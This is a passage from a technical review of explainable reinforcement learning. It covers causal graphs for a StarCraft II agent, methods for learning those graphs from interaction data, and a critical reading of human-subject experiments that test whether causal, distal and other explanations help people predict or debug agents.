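The same measurement could check a distal explanation such as "train marine to enable attack", but the result would depend on which attacks were forbidden. Forbidding an attack in one exact state would have almost no effect, since the agent could attack a moment later in a slightly different state. If all attacks were forbidden, the agent could earn no reward and would have no reason to prefer any action to another, so everything it had done before would seem to depend on attacking. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez avoided this problem by making sure that the agent could still solve each maze when any one decision was forbidden.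 In StarCraft II, forbidding attacks for the next few minutes might be a workable compromise.

They acknowledge that the score can also miss a link when an action serves either of two purposes. Suppose the coffee robot visits a shop that sells both coffee and umbrellas, and either would be worth the trip. Forbidding just one purchase leaves the other as a reason to go, so both scores are 0, and only forbidding both would show why the robot went.

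The greatest obstacle is training time. Planning again is quick in a small maze, but a StarCraft II agent must be fully retrained for each later action under test. Two runs of the same training algorithm can also produce different policies by chance, so a change in how often the agent trains marines might have nothing to do with the ban. Separating the ban's effect from chance would take several runs with the ban and several without. For agents that they can only observe, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez offer a partial alternative, which is to infer a reward function from the recorded behaviour and plan with that. The inferred scores became more accurate as the demonstrations became more varied, but these tests used 10,000 trajectories from small environments with known rules, and StarCraft II is far larger.

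Retraining also produces a new agent, and it is this agent that stops training marines. The original agent, with its fixed policy, would continue because it has no information that attacks will be unavailable. A high score therefore shows that the training process favoured marines because of later attacks. This is a good reason to describe marines as preparation, but it does not show that the trained agent takes the attack into account when it acts.

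Bush and colleagues looked for something similar in their Sokoban agent by training probes, simple classifiers that take the agent's internal activity as input, to predict its action one to 10 steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes given just the board. The agent's internal plan contains possible paths, and it is usually unclear which one the agent will follow. The agent apparently does not store a list of the actions it will take, so an explanation that names one future action may be more definite than anything the agent represents internally.

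Listeners are likely to take such an explanation as evidence of intent. In *Acting knowingly*, Hilton, McClure and Moir (2016) report four experiments on opportunity chains, in which a physical event gives someone the chance to bring about an outcome. Participants judged the person's action to be more of a cause if the person knew about the opportunity, apparently because they inferred that the person intended the outcome. "The agent trained a marine to enable an attack" encourages the same inference, although the software hasn't checked the agent's purpose or whether the attack depended on the marine. "The agent usually attacks after training marines" would describe only what the network has learned.

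## Learning the causal graph from interaction data

The hand-drawn StarCraft II graph has no variable for minerals and no arrow from supply depots to barracks. Yu and colleagues learned a graph from records of play in their smaller StarCraft II game, and it includes both. But it has no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of minerals, which any player would have included.

The most direct way to learn an action influence model is to group the records by action and learn a separate graph from each group. Like fitting a separate equation for each action, this leaves few records for rare actions and cannot work when actions are continuous. Yu and colleagues also object to the computing time, but their estimate doesn't support this. They estimate that learning a graph from N records of n variables takes roughly n³N log N time. This is almost proportional to N, so learning all the separate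 graphs should take about as long as learning one graph from all the records.

Their alternative is to learn a single graph from all the records, treating the action as an ordinary variable, and then work out which arrows matter under each action.

### A graph with two layers

The inputs in each record are the current state variables and the action. The outputs are the next values of the state variables, plus "outcome variables" for events that are not part of the state, such as a crash or the fuel burned during the step. The user defines the reward as a sum of separate terms calculated from the record, so the software does not have to learn it.

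In the two-square Vacuum world, the inputs are the cleaner's position, whether each square is clean, and the action (left, right or suck). The outputs are the next values of the three state variables and an outcome called failure, which is true when the cleaner drives into a wall. Every arrow runs from an input to an output, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible arrows. If no new dirt appears, the rules of this world give 10 of them:

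| Output | Causes in the single graph | Causes under "left" or "right" | Causes under "suck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position | Position, action | None | Position |
| Square 1 clean next | Position, square 1 clean, action | Square 1 clean | Position, square 1 clean |
| Square 2 clean next | Position, square 2 clean, action | Square 2 clean | Position, square 2 clean |
| Failure | Position, action | Position | None |

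The last two columns show the action influence model. "Left" always puts the cleaner in the left square, wherever it started, so no state variable affects its next position under that action.

The two-layer design assumes that the outputs are independent once the inputs are fixed. Suppose the cleaner's wheels sometimes slipped, which left it in place and also counted as a failure. Position and failure would then vary together because of something that is not an input, and the graph cannot represent this.

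### Testing each arrow

The software decides on each arrow with a conditional independence test. For an input u_i and an output v_j, the rule is:

u_i is a cause of v_j if and only if u_i and v_j are dependent given all the other inputs

To test whether position affects failure, we compare records with the same action and the same dirt but different positions. Among the records where the cleaner went left, it hit the wall when it started in square 1 but not when it started in square 2, so we keep the arrow from position to failure. If we vary only the dirt in square 2, failure never changes, so there is no arrow from that dirt to failure.

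Ordinary correlation would produce false arrows because the agent's choices depend on the state. A cleaner in square 1 usually stays to clean if the square is dirty and moves on if it is not. The dirt in square 1 therefore predicts the cleaner's next position without directly affecting it. The correlation disappears when we compare only records with the same action. Random actions would not remove the need for this step, because two state variables can be correlated through something that affected both earlier.

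With continuous variables, exact matches are too rare for such comparisons. Yu and colleagues use the method from Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt's *Fast Conditional Independence Test for Vector Variables with Large Sample Sizes* (2018). It trains decision trees to predict one variable from the others, with and without a given input, and checks whether that input improves the predictions. Chalupka and colleagues first tried neural networks but chose trees because they are fast and have only one setting to adjust.

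Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that if a conditional independence test limits false alarms for every possible distribution of continuous variables, it has no power to detect any real dependence. A usable test therefore has to assume something about the data, for example that a decision tree can learn the relationship.

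### Which way the threshold works

The test gives a p-value, which is low when the data would be surprising if the input had no effect. The software keeps an arrow if the p-value is below a threshold, η. A smaller η requires stronger evidence and leaves fewer arrows.

Yu and colleagues contradict themselves within one paragraph about the effect of lowering the threshold. They first write that a lower threshold gives a sparser graph with lower accuracy, then that it gives a denser graph with higher accuracy. The first statement is right and agrees with the theorem in their appendix that, if η₁ ≤ η₂, predictions from the η₁ graph are on average at least as far from the truth as those from the η₂ graph.

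The proof of this theorem wrongly assumes that a false cause adds nothing to a prediction. A false cause can help if it is correlated with a true one that is missing from the graph. The theorem still holds, because a perfectly trained predictor cannot get worse when it has more inputs. But for the same reason, predictive accuracy is not a good way to choose η, since with enough data a graph with every possible arrow would do at least as well as any other.

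The thresholds in the experiments were mostly loose. For Build-Marine, the StarCraft II game, η was 0.15. That graph has seven inputs and six outputs, so 42 arrows are possible. If 25 of them do not exist in the game and the p-values are accurate, the graph will still include about four of those 25. For the LunarLander task with continuous throttles, Yu and colleagues used 0.05 when explaining an agent and 0.4 when training one.

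### From one graph to a graph for each action

After choosing the arrows, the software trains a small neural network for each output, using only that output's causes as inputs. The network includes an attention mechanism, which gives each cause a weight. From the action, the network calculates a query vector q. Each state variable i has a learned key vector k_i, and its weight is

α_i = exp(k_i · q) / (1 + Σ exp(k · q))

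where the sum covers all the state variables that are causes of this output. The action itself gets the remaining weight, so the weights add up to 1. The network multiplies each weight by a vector calculated from that variable's value, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability distribution for the output.

The weights depend on the action but not on the values of the state variables. To get the graph for an action, the software removes every state variable whose weight is below a cut-off, τ. The table shows an example for "square 1 clean next", with invented scores for k · q and a cut-off of 0.1.

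| Action | Score for position | Score for square 1 clean | Weight of position | Weight of square 1 clean | Causes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suck | 2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | Both |
| Left | −2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.95 | Square 1 clean |

This also works for continuous actions, because the network can calculate the result of a query for any throttle setting, including one not in the records.

However, a variable with a weight of only 0.05 can still change the prediction a great deal, because the network multiplies the weight by another learned quantity, which may be large. The weights must also sum to 1, so if an output has 12 equally important causes, each gets a weight of about 0.08 and a cut-off of 0.1 removes them all. Yu and colleagues consider a high cut-off tolerable because the graph is meant for explanation, where leaving out minor influences is an advantage.

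### Following the chain to a reward

To explain an action, the software simulates the next few steps with the learned model and the agent's policy, or uses the real records if they exist. It draws one copy of the two-layer graph for each step, using the arrows for the action taken at that step, and connects the copies in order. It then finds every path from the starting state variables to the rewards that interest the user. At the first step only, an output gets no incoming arrows if the action is not one of its causes in the single graph, since the choice of action made no difference to it.

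This procedure can miss the reason for an action, as an example from the Vacuum world shows. Suppose the cleaner earns a reward for each square it cleans. It is in square 1, which is clean, and square 2 is dirty. It moves right to reach square 2, then sucks up the dirt. But under "right", the next position has no cause among the state variables, so no path from the starting state passes through it. The search finds only the path through the dirt in square 2, which "right" did not affect. Starting the search from the action as well would solve this. In practice, the attention mechanism may hide the problem by wrongly giving the old position some weight.

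In LunarLander, the learned chain matches the physics. The engines change the lander's horizontal, vertical and rotational speeds, which then change its angle and distance from the target. The Build-Marine chain includes two rules missing from the hand-drawn graph, that a barracks requires a depot and that building requires money.

### How accurate are the learned graphs?

No one knows the full causal graph of StarCraft II, so Yu and colleagues built a test environment from known equations. It has five state variables and four actions. One variable, x₃, increases by the value of x₁ under the first action, by the value of x₂ under the second, and by a fixed 5 or 10 under the other two. Another variable rises at every step. Since x₁ also tends to rise, the two are strongly correlated, although neither affects the other.

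With five inputs, five outputs and four actions, there are 100 possible arrows, and the equations contain 26 of them. Yu and colleagues do not define their accuracy measure, but if it counts all 100, the results look like this:

| Method | Accuracy | Average number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One graph, then attention | 99.3% | 0.7 |
| A separate graph for each action | 97.0% | 3 |
| Attention with no causal discovery | 90.0% | 10 |
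| A graph with no arrows (for comparison) | 74% | 26 |

By this count, attention alone makes 10 mistakes about a system with 26 real arrows, which is much worse than 90% sounds. The combined method does very well, but in a system with only five variables, all of which it can observe.

In Build-Marine, the network using attention alone, without causal discovery, mistakenly gave game time a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots. The resulting explanation would be that building depots brings their number to 4 because the time is 140. Time predicts the number of depots well because the agent always builds more as a match goes on, but in the graph from the independence tests, time affects only its own next value.

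Yu and colleagues trained agents with their causal models in four environments, and these agents learned about as well as agents trained with dense models, in which every input can affect every output. Compared with agents that had no model, the agents with causal models learned faster in CartPole and the discrete-action version of LunarLander, and reached higher scores in Build-Marine. In the continuous version of LunarLander, their final scores were similar but their learning was more stable. These results suggest that removing arrows reduces performance only slightly. They do not show that the remaining arrows are correct, because the dense models included every false arrow and performed about as well.

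### Effects that the agent never reveals

Suppose a sensible cleaner in Vacuum world always sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. It never drives into a wall, so failure is always false in its records and the tests find no causes of failure. Its position and the state of both squares also determine its action, so no two records have the same state and different actions. The tests therefore cannot find an arrow from the action to anything, and the learned graph would show the cleaner's actions as having no effect.

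Yu and colleagues prove that the tests find the same causes under any policy. The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that two variables are independent in the data only when the structure of the graph makes them so. The paper cites research showing that coincidental independence is extremely rare. But a policy that always takes the same action in the same state also breaks the assumption, and training often pushes agents towards such policies.

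Adding noise to the policy helps for this reason. If the cleaner chose at random on a tenth of its steps, it would go left from square 1 about 3% of the time, and the records would show both the failure and the effect of the action. Yu and colleagues added noise to their trained LunarLander agent when they collected 150,000 records from it. Such noise reveals the effects of single actions, but it is much less likely to reveal something that takes a long series of unusual choices, such as the income from a large number of workers.

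Even with noise, the tests found no causes for "rest", the outcome that records whether the lander has come to rest. Yu and colleagues first attribute this to the policy, which gave too few opportunities to reveal the causes. They then conclude that resting "is not an important consideration in the agent's policy", but this does not follow. The graph describes the environment, and they fitted it after the agent had finished training. Coming to rest earns a reward in this task, and in the standard version of LunarLander it also ends the episode. Even an agent that landed perfectly every time would therefore produce only one record of resting per episode, among hundreds of flying. Similarly, the careful cleaner's records contain no collisions even if it learned to avoid walls. A better test of whether resting matters to the agent would be to remove the reward for it, retrain the agent and see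 whether its landings change.

The arrow from workers to money is missing for a similar reason. The agent rarely built extra workers, so their number varied too little to show any effect on income. But here the agent also learned from the model used to explain it. If the model does not connect workers with money, simulated matches will not show the benefit of building workers, and the agent has less reason to try. The records then continue to lack the evidence that would correct the graph. The software updates the graph every few rounds of training, so chance exploration could have supplied that evidence, but it evidently had not by the end. For this agent, it is more reasonable to conclude that income from workers played little part in its choices, in which case the graph would be informative about the agent even though it omits a real effect in the game.

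### Looking for counterexamples

We can train an agent to look for causal effects instead of waiting for it to reveal them by chance. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon tried this in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020), using a small grid world where an agent eats food to stay healthy and collects keys to open chests. In two of their three maps, the agent usually had a key by the time it reached the food. The food sensor was also unreliable and sometimes showed food in empty squares. Models trained on data from a random agent, or from one pursuing the game's normal reward, therefore tended to learn that keys improve health.

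To correct this, the agent has to open a chest, which uses up the key, and then eat without one. Volodin and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding an agent for finding such situations:

- To test an arrow, they rewarded the agent for making the supposed cause high and the supposed effect low.
- To test a variable, they rewarded it for setting that variable to a chosen value while keeping everything else as similar as possible.
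- To test the whole graph, they rewarded it for reaching situations that the model predicted badly.

After each round, they added the new data and fitted the graph again. All three methods found the correct graph more often than ordinary play did, and rewarding bad predictions worked best on the map where they compared the methods. The other two methods depend on choosing the right arrow or variable to test, which becomes harder as the number of variables grows.

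Rewarding the agent when the model predicts badly also seems the best way to find the missing arrow from workers to money in Build-Marine. The first method tests only arrows already in the graph, so it would never test this one. But a model without the arrow would underestimate the income of an agent with many workers, so rewarding the agent for such errors would encourage it to build workers.

### Learning the variables as well

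Volodin and colleagues still designed the variables by hand. In the later master's thesis *CauseOccam*, Volodin (2021) tried to learn the variables and the graph together from screen pixels. One neural network converts the image into a few numbers, and a second predicts their next values. Training removes as many arrows from the graph as possible while keeping the predictions accurate. A third network is trained to reconstruct the image or predict the reward from the same numbers. Without it, the first network could output constants, which are easy to predict but carry no information about the image.

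One test environment displays five counters as images, with the pixels scrambled. Each of five actions adds 1 to one counter. Volodin expected a graph with 24 arrows, but the software found a correct graph with fewer. It had learned variables for four of the counters and one for the number of steps so far. Every step adds 1 to some counter, so the fifth counter equals the number of steps minus the sum of the other four.

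This is elegant but makes a poor basis for explanations. If a user asked why the agent took the fifth action, the graph would have no variable for the counter that this action changes. The graph with the fewest arrows may not use the variables people think in. The learned variables also have no names, and Volodin suggests using other interpretability techniques to work out what they mean. The method took seven and a half hours on the five counters. It sometimes got stuck on graphs with too many arrows, even in a simpler environment.

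Herlau and Larsen (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, aimed for a single yes-or-no variable that would be useful to the agent. Mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through something in between. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, gives the example of food that prevents scurvy through the vitamin C it contains. In Herlau and Larsen's method, the cause is the choice between two policies, and the result Y is whether the agent reaches its goal. The variable Z comes in between. Policy a tries to reach the goal. Policy b tries to make Z true and then hands over to policy a. The software looks for the Z that maximises the natural indirect effect:

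NIE = (E[Y | Z = 1, a] − E[Y | Z = 0, a]) × (P(Z = 1 | b) − P(Z = 1 | a))

The first factor is large if reaching the goal is much more likely when Z is true. The second is large if an agent that tries to make Z true does so more often than one that does not try. "Reached the goal" would score perfectly on the first factor but zero on the second, because both policies would be trying to reach the goal.

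They tested this in a maze where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Policy a succeeded in 24% of episodes. The learned Z closely tracked whether the door had been opened. Policy a succeeded 41% of the time when Z was true and never when it was false. These figures imply that Z was true in about 59% of policy a's episodes, compared with 79% for policy b, so the NIE was roughly 0.41 × 0.20 = 0.08. When the agent followed policy b first, the success rate rose to 30%.

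Herlau and Larsen point out that policy a has to be imperfect for this to work. If it always opened the door, policy b could not do so more often, the second factor would be zero, and the software would have no basis for choosing the door as its variable. They defend this requirement by arguing that an agent with a perfect policy has nothing to gain from a simple causal model. But a person watching the agent might still gain a lot from one, and people usually want explanations of trained agents that perform well. Records from earlier in training, when the agent still failed to open some doors, would be more useful for finding such a variable.

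### Drawn and learned graphs compared

In StarCraft II, the hand-drawn graph omitted a rule of the game that its designers had forgotten but that was learned from the data. The learned graph omitted the income from workers, which an experienced player could have added in seconds. A sensible procedure would combine the two approaches by having a person draw the graph, software test every possible arrow, and the person review each disagreement.

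That review would be easier if learned graphs distinguished two reasons for a missing arrow. In some cases, the input varied widely while everything else stayed similar, and the output did not change, which is good evidence of no effect. In others, as with workers, the input hardly varied, so the records contain almost no evidence either way. The published graphs omit the arrow in both cases. Marking the untested pairs would have warned readers about workers and "rest" and given an exploring agent a list of things to try.

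People still have to choose the variables and actions when the arrows are learned from data. StarCraft II's interface provides hundreds of variables, too many for the tests, so Yu and colleagues reduced them to six. Their graph includes money only because they chose to record it. They also reduced the actions to a choice of what to build, and used simple rules to decide where to put it. They describe the need for predefined variables as a weakness of the method.

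## Testing whether the explanations help people

An explanation, even one from a perfect graph, is useful only if the person reading it can tell what the agent is doing. Madumal and colleagues tested this in two experiments, both with hand-drawn graphs. The first compared the original explanations with an older method and with no explanation. The second, reported in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether explanations with a surrogate tree and a later action worked better than the original ones.

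### One match, 120 people

The first experiment had 120 participants, all from the United States. They took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Every clip came from a single 22-minute recording of the StarCraft II agent playing against the game's built-in opponent. The experiment had four stages:

1. Participants watched five clips to learn to recognise the agent's actions. Anyone who then failed to identify the actions could not continue.
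2. They watched five clips of 15 seconds each. After each one, they could ask "why" or "why not" about any action, as often as they liked, and then rated the explanations.
3. They watched eight new clips of 10 seconds each and predicted what the agent would do next.
4. They rated their trust in the agent.

Participants could answer four of the eight prediction questions by applying a causal chain they had already seen to different numbers. The other four required them to combine chains from different clips. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned nothing, so the maximum score was 16.

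Each participant belonged to one of four groups of 30.

| Group | What participants received | Mean score | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Answers from the action influence model, with the relevant part of the graph | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal | The same, with a graph that also included atomic actions (the small steps within an action) | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variables | Statements that an action is likely to increase some variable, with a diagram | 8.97 | 56% |
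| None | The clips without explanations | 8.53 | 53% |

The relevant-variable statements followed a template from a 2009 method by Khan, Poupart and Black. The percentages come from a second analysis, in which the researchers gave no points for "I don't know". This lowered the means by at most 0.1, so participants chose that option at most about six times in 960 answers.

The scores differed significantly overall (p = 0.003). The next table compares each pair of groups, with p-values adjusted for making six comparisons.

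| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal − none | 2.40 | 0.53 to 4.27 | 0.006 |
| Causal − relevant variables | 1.97 | 0.10 to 3.83 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal − none | 1.67 | −0.20 to 3.53 | 0.097 |
| Detailed causal − relevant variables | 1.23 | −0.63 to 3.10 | 0.316 |
| Causal − detailed causal | 0.73 | −1.13 to 2.60 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variables − none | 0.43 | −1.43 to 2.30 | 0.930 |

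(The paper's text swaps the first two p-values, but its table has them in the right places.)

A correct answer is worth two points, so causal explanations helped people get about 1.2 more predictions right out of eight. The interval is wide, and the true benefit could be anywhere from a quarter of a prediction to two predictions. The detailed version did not significantly beat either baseline, but it was not significantly worse than the simpler version, so the experiment doesn't show that extra detail is harmful.

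It is harder to say how well the participants understood the agent, because the paper doesn't make clear whether each question offered two or three actions besides "I don't know". If there were two, random guessing would get four of the eight questions right on average, close to the 4.2 that the group without explanations got. If there were three, guessing would get only 2.7 right, which would mean that group learned something from the clips alone.

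Within the causal group, participants who asked more questions did not score significantly higher (p = 0.33). If reading the explanations helped, we might expect those who read more to do better, although 30 people are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Participants also saw part of the causal graph beside each answer. They may have learned more from the graph than from the sentences, since the same few arrows appeared repeatedly. Including a group that received the text without the graph would have shown how much each contributed.

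### Satisfaction and trust

Participants rated the explanations on Hoffman and colleagues' five-point satisfaction scale. Causal explanations scored significantly higher than the relevant-variable statements for completeness (by 0.87 points), sufficient detail (1.01) and being satisfying (0.74). Compared with no explanation, they scored significantly higher only for sufficient detail (0.75 points, p = 0.039). Fewer differences were significant in this second comparison partly because participants rated the relevant-variable statements slightly below no explanation on every measure.

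For the fourth measure, participants rated whether the explanations helped them understand. The causal group's ratings were not significantly higher than either baseline group's, even though the causal group predicted the agent's actions better. People may be poor judges of how much an explanation has taught them.

The researchers had also expected that people who understood the agent better would trust it more. Participants rated their confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it was, but none of these ratings differed significantly between groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". The second suggestion is a good reason not to treat the result as a failure, because understanding a mediocre agent should not make someone trust it more. Comparing groups is also an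 indirect test, since the hypothesis is about individuals. The researchers do not report whether the participants with the highest prediction scores also gave the highest trust ratings, which would have been a more direct test.

### Three scenarios, 90 people

The second experiment also recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, this time only those with the site's "master" status and an approval rate of at least 95%. After excluding 16 people for careless answers and similar problems, the researchers had 90 participants. They used the StarCraft II software to create three scenarios:

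- In the adversarial scenario, the agent builds a base and destroys the enemy's, as before.
- In the rescue scenario, it uses an aircraft to find a missing unit and bring it home, while an armed unit helps against enemies.
- In the collaborative scenario, the agent and a person control separate halves of a map. Between them, they have to put up a series of structures that leads to an "elite" unit, which the person then takes to a base.

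Every participant saw all three scenarios, one with no explanations, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations. Thirty people saw each combination of scenario and explanation condition. For each scenario, participants watched four clips with any explanations they were assigned, then answered questions about four new clips, choosing from three actions and "I don't know". They predicted the agent's next action in the adversarial and rescue scenarios, and answered "What would you do next?" in the collaborative one.

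The table gives the number of correct answers out of 120 for each combination (30 people with four answers each). The counts were calculated from the published test statistics. The percentages come from the paper, which rounds them down.

| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal | p, distal against causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 46 (38%) | 64 (53%) | 72 (60%) | 0.325 |
| Rescue | 75 (62%) | 86 (71%) | 97 (80%) | 0.221 |
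| Collaborative | 56 (46%) | 61 (50%) | 98 (81%) | < 0.001 |

One row of the published results gives the causal figure for the adversarial scenario as 50%, but the test statistic in that row fits only 53%.

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios. They were significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario, where the gap was 37 correct answers. The abstract of *Distal Explanations* is misleading because it describes improved outcomes over three scenarios compared with both baselines.

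The experiment also repeated the first experiment's main comparison, between causal explanations and no explanation in an ordinary match. The benefit was 15 percentage points both times (68% against 53%, then 53% against 38%), which makes the original finding more credible. Causal explanations helped less in the other two scenarios. In the collaborative one, they produced only five more correct answers than no explanation, which partly accounts for the large advantage of distal explanations over causal ones there.

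Participants' ratings follow much the same pattern. The next table gives the percentage of 5-out-of-5 ratings, with distal explanations first in each pair.

| Measure | Adversarial | Rescue | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56 / 45 | 33 / 35 | 40 / 20 |
| Sufficient detail | 56 / 40 | 35 / 34 | 41 / 18 |
| Satisfying | 46 / 40 | 29 / 36 | 42 / 23 |
| Understanding | 46 / 39 | 35 / 37 | 42 / 19 |

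All four differences in the collaborative scenario were significant, as was the one for sufficient detail in the adversarial scenario (p = 0.014). In the rescue scenario, causal explanations received slightly more ratings of 5 on three of the four measures. Counting only the 5s discards information, because a change from 1 to 4 doesn't affect the result.

At the end of the experiment, participants also compared causal and distal explanations side by side, using a slider to show which they preferred. The paper does not report the results, although this was the most direct comparison of the two.

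### How far the statistics can be trusted

The main tests of prediction in the second experiment treat the 120 answers in each cell as if they came from 120 people. But someone who understands the agent tends to get several answers right, so four answers from one person contain less information than four answers from different people. Treating them as independent makes the p-values too small.

*Distal Explanations* also reports t-tests based on each person's total, which avoid this problem and supply the p-values in the table of correct answers. Both kinds of test lead to the same conclusions about distal versus causal explanations. But in the adversarial scenario, the p-value for causal explanations versus no explanations rises from 0.019 to 0.056.

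The p-values from the t-tests match those of a paired test, which is meant for two scores from the same person. But within each scenario, different people received the distal and causal explanations, so any pairing between them was arbitrary. A standard test for separate groups could give the borderline result a p-value above or below 0.05, but the large difference in the collaborative scenario would probably remain significant.

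The researchers also made little use of their design's main advantage. Each participant received all three types of explanation, so an analysis could have accounted for some people being better at these questions than others. Across the three scenarios, participants gave 177 correct answers out of 360 without explanations, 211 with causal ones and 267 with distal ones. A statistical model that included the person, the scenario and the explanation might have shown a general advantage for distal explanations that separate tests on groups of 30 were too weak to detect.

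Both experiments tested only a small number of situations, and no statistical test can make up for that. The first used eight test clips from one match and the second used four per scenario, so a few clips that happened to suit one type of explanation could have affected the results considerably. Each experiment also included only one competing method, which was ten years old in the first and the group's own earlier work in the second.

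### Could distal explanations give away the answer?

A distal explanation includes an action that the agent is likely to take later, and participants in the prediction task say which action it will take next. People who received distal explanations may therefore have scored well by memorising which actions follow which, without understanding why. The paper does not discuss this possibility, which is inferred from its description of the materials.

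Participants read explanations only for the earlier clips, and the test clips showed new situations, so nobody read an explanation that directly answered a test question. But the earlier explanations could still hint at the answers. If a participant had read that the agent trains marines "to enable the action attack", then "attack" would be an obvious guess when a test clip showed the agent training marines.

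If this fully explained the results, distal explanations should have had a large advantage in the adversarial scenario, where that example comes from, but they produced only eight more correct answers out of 120 than causal ones. The large advantage was in the collaborative scenario, where participants chose their own next action. Naming the next structure in the series would have helped them a great deal, and an explanation in a real team could reasonably do that. However, the definition allows the software to name only the agent's actions, not the person's. Judging how much the explanations gave away would require all the explanations and questions from that scenario.

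*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, by Gyevnar and Towers (2025), makes a related criticism of next-action prediction and cites the original action influence study as an example of the method. They argue that an explanation tested this way cannot include the next action, although some users may need exactly that information. They also warn that the next action may be easy to guess, and that predicting it gives little information about an agent that takes thousands of steps to reach its goal.

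A useful control would be to give one group a plain description of the agent's next action, without reasons. In the StarCraft II experiment, this group might read "after training marines, the agent usually attacks". If this group predicted the agent's actions as well as the people who received distal explanations, the causal part of those explanations would not have improved predictions.

A second control group, given the surrogate tree's reasons without the later action, is necessary because distal explanations differ from causal ones in two ways. They name a later action, and they include numbers from the tree, such as the 18 soldiers described as "optimal" in the published example. A participant who remembers that number can predict more training when the agent has 10 soldiers and an attack when it has 25. The causal explanations include no such threshold. The higher scores could therefore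 come from the tree, the later action or both, and only this control group could separate their effects. The earlier finding that people often mention future actions when they explain an agent in their own words does not show which addition raised the scores.

### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers rely too heavily on satisfaction scales, including the one used in both StarCraft II experiments. Ratings measure opinions, and they can depend on who the participants are and how the questions are worded. Gyevnar and Towers recommend keeping the ratings but comparing them with performance, because an explanation that makes people confident but wrong may be worse than none. To measure performance, they propose tests based on two practical uses of explanations.

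To test whether explanations help people debug an agent, experimenters could ask participants not only to predict its next action but also to identify its overall goal or current sub-goal, or to work out what would have to change for it to act differently. Asking about the overall goal would be useless for action influence models, since almost all their explanations state it. Asking what would have to change suits them better. After reading several explanations, a participant could say, for a new situation, how many barracks the agent would need to have before it built a depot instead. The experimenter could then check the answer against the trained agent.

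The second use is teamwork. Its measures include how much a team achieves, how long it takes and how often its members get in each other's way. The collaborative scenario was well suited to measuring these, but participants only watched clips and chose actions from a list. Letting them play with the agent and recording how often they produced the elite unit would have been a more convincing test.

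Prior knowledge is another problem, whichever measure researchers choose. *Distal Explanations* acknowledges that common sense may have helped participants, especially in the adversarial and rescue scenarios. In the rescue scenario, participants who received no explanations still answered 62% of the questions correctly. Self-reported experience with StarCraft II did not correlate significantly with scores in either experiment, but even people who have never played the game can guess that a rescuer will pick someone up.

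Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by disguising their game. Their method trains a separate model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward c. It learns in much the same way as Q-learning, but from the size of that one reward:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

To answer a "why not" question, the software simulates both the agent's choice and the user's alternative, then reports which rewards and dangers have the most influence along each path. An answer might be that going up would take the agent near the stairs, where it could fall, and that going down is safer. The method needs a simulator and a description of each source of reward, but no causal graph.

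For their second experiment, the researchers had 96 people watch an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They replaced the artwork with unrelated pictures so that knowing Minecraft would not help. Among the 32 people who received experiential explanations, 13 predicted correctly before reading an explanation and 23 did afterwards. The number stayed at nine in a group that received only the agent's numerical estimates, and fell from 12 to 11 in a group without explanations. Of seven satisfaction measures, only the one for sufficient detail differed significantly. As in the first StarCraft II experiment, people's ratings poorly reflected how much they had learned.

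The explanations in the Crafter experiment may also have given away answers. The sample explanation lists what the agent will prioritise next, and participants then have to predict its follow-up action. Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue that the explanations cannot have given the answers directly because some participants also used other information. But people can add their own reasoning to an answer they have already been given, so this does not rule out the possibility.

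Their first experiment, with 81 people, was better in this respect because participants had to apply what they had learned to a new layout. The agent crossed a small grid that contained a dangerous object, and participants did not know which object it was. The software ensured that everyone's first prediction was wrong, then tested them on two more grids. Of the people who received experiential explanations, 18 of 21 got both predictions right, compared with 14 of 21 who saw the agent's average values, 12 of 19 who saw a heatmap of those values, and 11 of 20 who received no explanation. Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant.

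### Finding out why an agent failed

In all these experiments, the agent was reasonably competent, so participants could do well by assuming it would act sensibly. People may need explanations most when an agent does not act sensibly. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested this case with a simulated robot that was supposed to make coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. They trained the robot in an unchanging kitchen, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that it failed or worked inefficiently.

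Their explanations come from a reverse world model, which starts from the state that the desired action would have led to and predicts the state before it. This prediction is a picture of what the robot would have needed to see to take that action. All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and received four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture. Participants had to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

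Participants who saw the generated pictures found the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. They took about as long as the others, reported less mental effort and were more satisfied. Unlike the participants in the StarCraft II study, they also reported more trust, even though the robot had gone wrong in every video. One of the questions asked whether they were wary of "the tool", so some people may have been rating the pictures rather than the robot.

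This test is much more practical than asking people to predict the next action, because someone who finds the moved object can put it back. But the comparison group had no picture of how the kitchen was supposed to look. The robot had trained only in the original kitchen, so the generated pictures probably resembled it, and participants could have found the fault by spotting the difference. An ordinary photograph of the original kitchen might have worked just as well. Without a group that saw such a photograph, the experiment cannot show that people needed to know anything about the robot.

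### What people prefer to read

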